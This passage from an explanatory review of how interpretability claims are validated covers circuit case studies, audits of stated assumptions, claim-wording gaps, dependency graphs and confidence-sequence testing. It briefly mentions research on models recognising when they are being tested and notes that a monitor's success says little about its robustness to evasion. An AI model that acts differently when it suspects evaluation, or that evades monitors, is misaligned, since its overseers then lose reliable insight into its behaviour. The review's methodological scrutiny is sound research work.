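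Other parts of the theory have no matching evidence. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found separate specialised processors or the recurrent loops through which a brain is supposed to broadcast information. They observe some competition for a place in the J-space, but do not know whether it resembles the sudden "ignition" that the theory describes. They take no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside introduction that works through a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the findings do not establish whether subjective experience is present.

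Anthropic invited comments on the study from outside experts, including two of the neuroscientists who developed global neuronal workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report exchanging several rounds of questions with one of the study's authors while the study was still changing, partly in response to the exchange. Experts therefore examined the study before publication, but they did not independently replicate it.

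The broader claim is also difficult to refute. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on it. Under that definition, no experiment could show that an automatic task depends on the J-space.

Duhem's problem arises again when an exchange fails. Exchanging number words rarely changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or that the workspace may represent them along directions the lens misses.

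## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases by what researchers claimed, how they tested it and what later work changed.

| Case | Links claimed | Tested singly | Whole-chain test | Strongest rival | Later revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets and induction | Roles, connections, algorithm | Query, key and value; counting and nesting | Causal scrubbing: 72% (brackets), 35% (standard induction account) | For induction, a fuller account that matches three tokens | The induction account, in five steps |
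| Modular addition and 2-SAT | All five | Each step | Prefix axioms | The Pizza algorithm | The inference from circles to the Clock |
| Group multiplication | All five | Weights and hidden layer | Compact proofs | Matrices and cosets rivalled each other | Both accounts, now combined in one |
| Indirect objects | Location, roles, connections, algorithm | Most roles; source of the position signal | Faithfulness (87%), completeness | A 13-head circuit that scored about as well | The meaning of the 87%; the algorithm beyond the templates |
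| Known mechanisms | Location, algorithm | Single parts, by swapping values | Accuracy, or agreement under swaps | Other circuits with equal scores | The idea that a perfect score leaves one explanation |
| Alpaca | Location, algorithm | None, because each swap tests both links together | Agreement under swaps: 90% and 86% | A match that the search itself creates | Only how much a high score proves |
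| Autoencoder features | Unit | What a latent fires on and misses; its effect | Faithfulness of circuits of latents | A dictionary from another seed or size | Labels such as "starts with S" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | All five, and the substitute's likeness to Haiku | Role of the "Texas" features | Predicted changes in Haiku's answers | The same output by another route | Nothing withdrawn; another method found hidden steps in newer models |

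### How the faulty links came to light

A good overall score often hid a faulty link, and researchers could rarely tell from a bad score where the fault was. The first bracket hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss even though it misdescribed two of the three heads. In the group multiplication case, Wu and colleagues had to inspect the weights to find out why some guarantees were low.

More specific tests exposed several faults. Redwood Research found the weakest part of the standard induction account by testing query, key and value separately, and Shi and colleagues found unnecessary connections in the indirect object circuit by removing connections one at a time. New inputs showed that the algorithm attributed to the same circuit gives no answer when both names occur twice. Lan and colleagues mention another retest, which appeared only as a comment on an online forum, in which a researcher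 applied causal scrubbing to the circuit. The researcher recovered only fractions of the original logit difference but was unsure how to interpret the numbers.

Rival explanations mattered most in the mathematical tasks, where the Pizza algorithm and the coset account both showed that earlier evidence fitted more than one explanation. But a rival helps only if somebody thinks of it, and researchers have listed every rival only for networks as small as the XOR ones. For sparse autoencoders, researchers discovered absorption by comparing them with an independent method, the linear probe.

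Most of the claims that failed involved an "only" or an "all", such as that the induction heads' query comes only from the current token, that the list of heads is complete, or that a latent fires on every word of its kind. One intervention can show that a part has an effect, but to support an "only", researchers have to exclude everything else. Claims that a part does something, such as that name movers copy names, have mostly survived. The main exception is the matrix account of group multiplication, which was at best incomplete about what the hidden layer does.

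The cases also differ in who could check them. Outside teams found the main faults in the work on modular addition, group multiplication and autoencoders, because they could train or download the networks themselves. Only Anthropic has Haiku's weights, and Anthropic itself reported most of the known weaknesses in the work on Haiku.

### Whether papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu audited ten papers to see whether each one states identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would single out the claimed cause. The sample includes the original studies of the indirect object circuit and Alpaca, and the study of dormant pathways by Makelov and colleagues. One coder searched the main text of each paper.

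| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could refute one? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it offer a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Both papers in the bottom right cell are critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately and do not present the counts as estimates for the whole field. Even a random sample of ten papers with no such section would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having one, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 5%.

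In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section. Lin and Liu call this finding robust, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. They could not have seen a section in the body of a paper, so the result was almost guaranteed and adds little to the result from the first ten papers.

The coders also judged whether each paper disclosed its assumptions at least partly, and agreed on 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case because it shows how hard the assumptions are to find. But their case would also have been stronger if the coders had agreed that the papers disclose nothing. Either 19 or 26 papers offered a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how the team resolved disagreements.

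Some of the audit's descriptions do not match the papers. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, but the indirect object circuit has 26. They also criticise Wang and colleagues for not engaging with the concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised, although Lin and Liu themselves say that study came a year later. Wang and colleagues had discovered backup heads and searched for cases in which their circuit was incomplete.

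The audit nevertheless records no test in that paper that could refute an assumption. It also records none in the Alpaca study, although Wu and colleagues ran their search on a model with random weights. That control bears directly on one of the assumptions Lin and Liu list, that the search finds genuine matches rather than statistical artefacts. These problems do not affect the count of dedicated sections, but they suggest that the audit is better at detecting whether authors label their assumptions than whether they test them.

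### What disclosure would require

Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics. An economist who claims that a training course raised wages has to say why the people who took it are comparable with those who did not. This convention did not end disputes about such claims, but it gave critics something definite to attack. For interpretability papers that make causal claims, Lin and Liu propose five requirements:

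1. The abstract says whether the claim is causal or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, measure how much the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

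The list for the indirect object circuit would include the claims that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways, that patching does not activate parallel ones, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu would have the team test the first two.

Proponents of sections that disclose a paper's assumptions consider the objection that these could become boilerplate, and answer that reviewers should distinguish real tests from perfunctory checklists. A more basic limit is that authors can disclose only the assumptions they are aware of. Stating that a latent fires on *every* word with its property would have given readers a reason to run the test that revealed absorption. Disclosure would have helped less with modular addition, because the authors would have had to consider an algorithm nobody had yet described.

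### Whether the wording outruns the method

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They used the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its lowest rung covers what occurs together, the middle rung what changes when someone intervenes, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. They assigned each claim one rung for its method and one for its language. If researchers can read a noun's number from a layer's activations, their method is on the lowest rung. If they then write that the layer "encodes" the number, Joshi and colleagues place that wording on the highest rung, two above the method.

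Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than their method supported, 23 of them by two rungs. Papers that searched for circuits had an average gap rate of 64%, compared with 35% for applied work. Papers often reported patching results as "the circuit", which suggests that there is only one. Claims of this kind fared worst in the eight cases.

The figure of 53.5% depends heavily on how the claims were coded. The main annotator was Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, with human oversight. When the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it found gaps in only 41.9% of claims. Seven language models all agreed on the size of the gap for 41.4% of claims. The coding rules ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". They also placed "encodes" on the highest rung, whereas the same paper's checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a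 statement of association.

Joshi and colleagues say nobody should cite the gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One of the papers they used to calibrate annotators described a fully reverse-engineered algorithm in strong language, and several groups had independently replicated its results. The study is useful evidence that readers can easily take claims to be stronger than the methods support, but it did not measure how often the claims are false.

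### Recording which claims depend on which

Disclosed assumptions remain scattered across papers, so when one paper refutes an assumption, researchers may never notice that claims in other papers rely on it. Lan and colleagues therefore propose an online platform where researchers record claims as nodes in a graph. A claim can be as narrow as the interpretation of a single plot. Each node links to the claims and assumptions that support it, down to statements that everyone in a debate accepts for now. If someone refutes a claim or assumption, the system lowers the scores of the claims that depend on it and alerts the people who follow them. Researchers who disagree about the dependencies can keep their own versions of the graph.

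The invented chain about "The keys to the cabinet" shows what such a graph can add. Suppose heads are suitable units, which leaves four claims. The location and role links each rest on one experiment, and each experiment rests on an assumption that is 90% likely to hold. If the assumption holds, the link is 95% likely to be true. If it fails, the experiment is worthless and the link is 45% likely. Each of these links therefore starts at

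$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90.$$

The connection link can be true only if the location and role links are both true, and the algorithm link can be true only if the connection link is true. Each of these two links is 90% likely to be true if the links it depends on are true.

In one version of the graph, the team tests the location link by mean ablation and the role link by examining the head's weights, so the two links rest on independent assumptions. In the other, the team tests both links by mean ablation on the same prompts, so they rest on the same assumption. Someone then shows that mean ablation on these prompts leaves the relevant information in place.

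| Claim | Separate assumptions: before | Separate assumptions: after | Shared assumption: before | Shared assumption: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 90% | 45% | 90% | 45% |
| Role | 90% | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Connection | 73% | 36% | 75% | 18% |
| Algorithm | 66% | 33% | 67% | 16% |

Before the refutation, the version with the shared assumption looks slightly better, because two links are more likely to both be true when they depend on the same assumption. Afterwards, its algorithm link is only half as likely to be true as the other version's. A reader who saw only the probabilities from before the refutation would miss this weakness, but would easily see it in a graph with two arrows from one assumption. The indirect object circuit has some of the protection of separate assumptions, because the evidence from the name movers' weights does not rely on ablation.

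The location link falls to 45% rather than zero because a claim can be true even when its evidence is worthless, so a system that rejected every conclusion based on a refuted assumption would overcorrect. Lan and colleagues describe updates that run from a claim to the claims that depend on it. A complete system would also have to update in the other direction, because a failed test of the algorithm should lower the probability of the earlier links too, as the Duhem problem shows.

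The platform doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues stress that its scores would be suggestions for people to check. They built a small auditing tool, in which a language model checks an explanation of a circuit for ten kinds of evidence. A toy explanation of an indirect object circuit met eight of the ten criteria. It failed the other two because it did not mention repeat runs with different random seeds or what happened to ties when components were removed. The tool reads reports and does not rerun experiments, so it could approve a false explanation that describes the right tests.

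### Testing while the results come in

Researchers often check an experiment's results as they arrive and stop when the results look convincing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance, so repeated checking makes false conclusions more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence sequences instead. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every run, and the probability that even one of these intervals misses the true value is at most 5%.

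The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and defines a score between 0 and 1 for each run. The researcher then estimates the average score over all those inputs and interventions. With 2,000 runs, a simple bound that works for any such score gives a margin of 0.03 on either side if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance, and 0.07 if the researcher may check after every run.

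A more efficient version treats the test as a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ before each run. After $n$ runs with scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the capital is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,(y_t - m)\bigr).$$

If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore reject any $m$ for which the capital reaches 20. Suppose $m$ is 0.90, every run scores 0.97 and the stake is always 0.5. Each run then multiplies the capital by 1.035, so the capital passes 20 after 88 runs. The method is fast when scores vary little, because the gambler then wins steadily.

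Asiaee applied this to circuits for the indirect object task by patching their normal activations into runs on altered prompts. It took 102 runs to establish that a circuit of 13 heads restores at least 90% of the logit difference on average, compared with 1,875 for the simple bound. But three name-mover heads reached the same threshold after 110 runs, so even a precise estimate of this score hardly distinguishes the 13-head circuit from the few heads that write the answer. The scores are also cut off at 0 and 1, which hides any cases above 100%.

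The choice of interventions can matter more than the statistics. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. When the test swapped each remaining unit with 10% probability, the smaller network agreed with the original in 99% of cases. At 50%, agreement fell to 69%. Researchers can focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided they weight the results to match the declared population. If they try one kind of intervention twice as often as declared, each of its results counts half as much.

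Asiaee's guarantee covers one quantity that the researcher specifies in advance, so it does not allow the researcher to revise the hypothesis freely. Someone who compares five circuits and reports the best has to divide the permitted error of 5% among them, leaving 1% for each. Redwood Research's revisions of the induction account would have needed a similar adjustment, and fresh text to test each new version. Asiaee also points out that the method reliably estimates a score but does not establish whether the explanation captures the causal structure.

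### Usefulness as validation

Some researchers prefer to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now works on problems it considers directly relevant to the safety of very capable AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real goal. The team advises researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting or probes, and to develop complicated ones only when these fail.

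Neel Nanda, first author on the modular addition study, is on this team. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In that work, simple steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations, had worked better than more complex methods.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. Gao argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to find out what is really going on in a model. One of his criteria is that a circuit should be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour under causal scrubbing or a successor method, with no loss of performance. Gao says every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics researchers can think of, so they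 have to use weaker ones. He sees progress as meeting stricter and stricter metrics, but researchers have little incentive to publish results that look unimpressive.

Gao's goal presupposes that there is an explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, but their argument relies partly on a conjecture. Doubts about the older approach predate the dispute. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), one contributor considered the field far from useful because its explanations accounted for so little of models' performance.

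Success on a practical task supports some links in a chain more than others. Suppose the team in the invented example reduces a model's agreement errors by amplifying the output of the layer-3 head. This is good evidence that the head can influence the choice of verb, which supports the location link. It is weaker evidence for the role link, because the repair could also work if the head merely tracked sentence length. It is almost no evidence about the connection, because the repair could work even if the layer-7 head played no part. If the repair failed, the chain could still be true, because the team might have amplified the signal too much or too little. A true explanation can also be useless in practice, as the one for modular addition largely is.

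Joshi and colleagues make a related argument against relying on usefulness alone. Success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite probes, built on sparse autoencoders, that failed when the data changed. Lan and colleagues add that researchers still have to define what "works well" means, and test on further benchmarks if the first proves unrepresentative of real use.

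The pragmatic standard is adequate when the goal is a working tool that will be used under conditions like those of the test. A monitor that detects some behaviour on new data better than simpler methods do is valuable even if its designers misunderstand why it works. But its success is much weaker evidence that it will work on a different model or against someone trying to evade it. To predict how it will behave in those cases, its designers need to know which mechanism it relies on, so they have to rule out rival explanations.

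A practical task can help decide between rival explanations if they predict different outcomes. In the invented example, the team could test an edit that reverses the subject's number but leaves the nearest noun unchanged. The agreement rule predicts that the verb will change, while the nearest-noun rule predicts that it won't. If the model switches from "are" to "is", the result counts against the nearest-noun rule, and the edit also gives people a way to control the verb.
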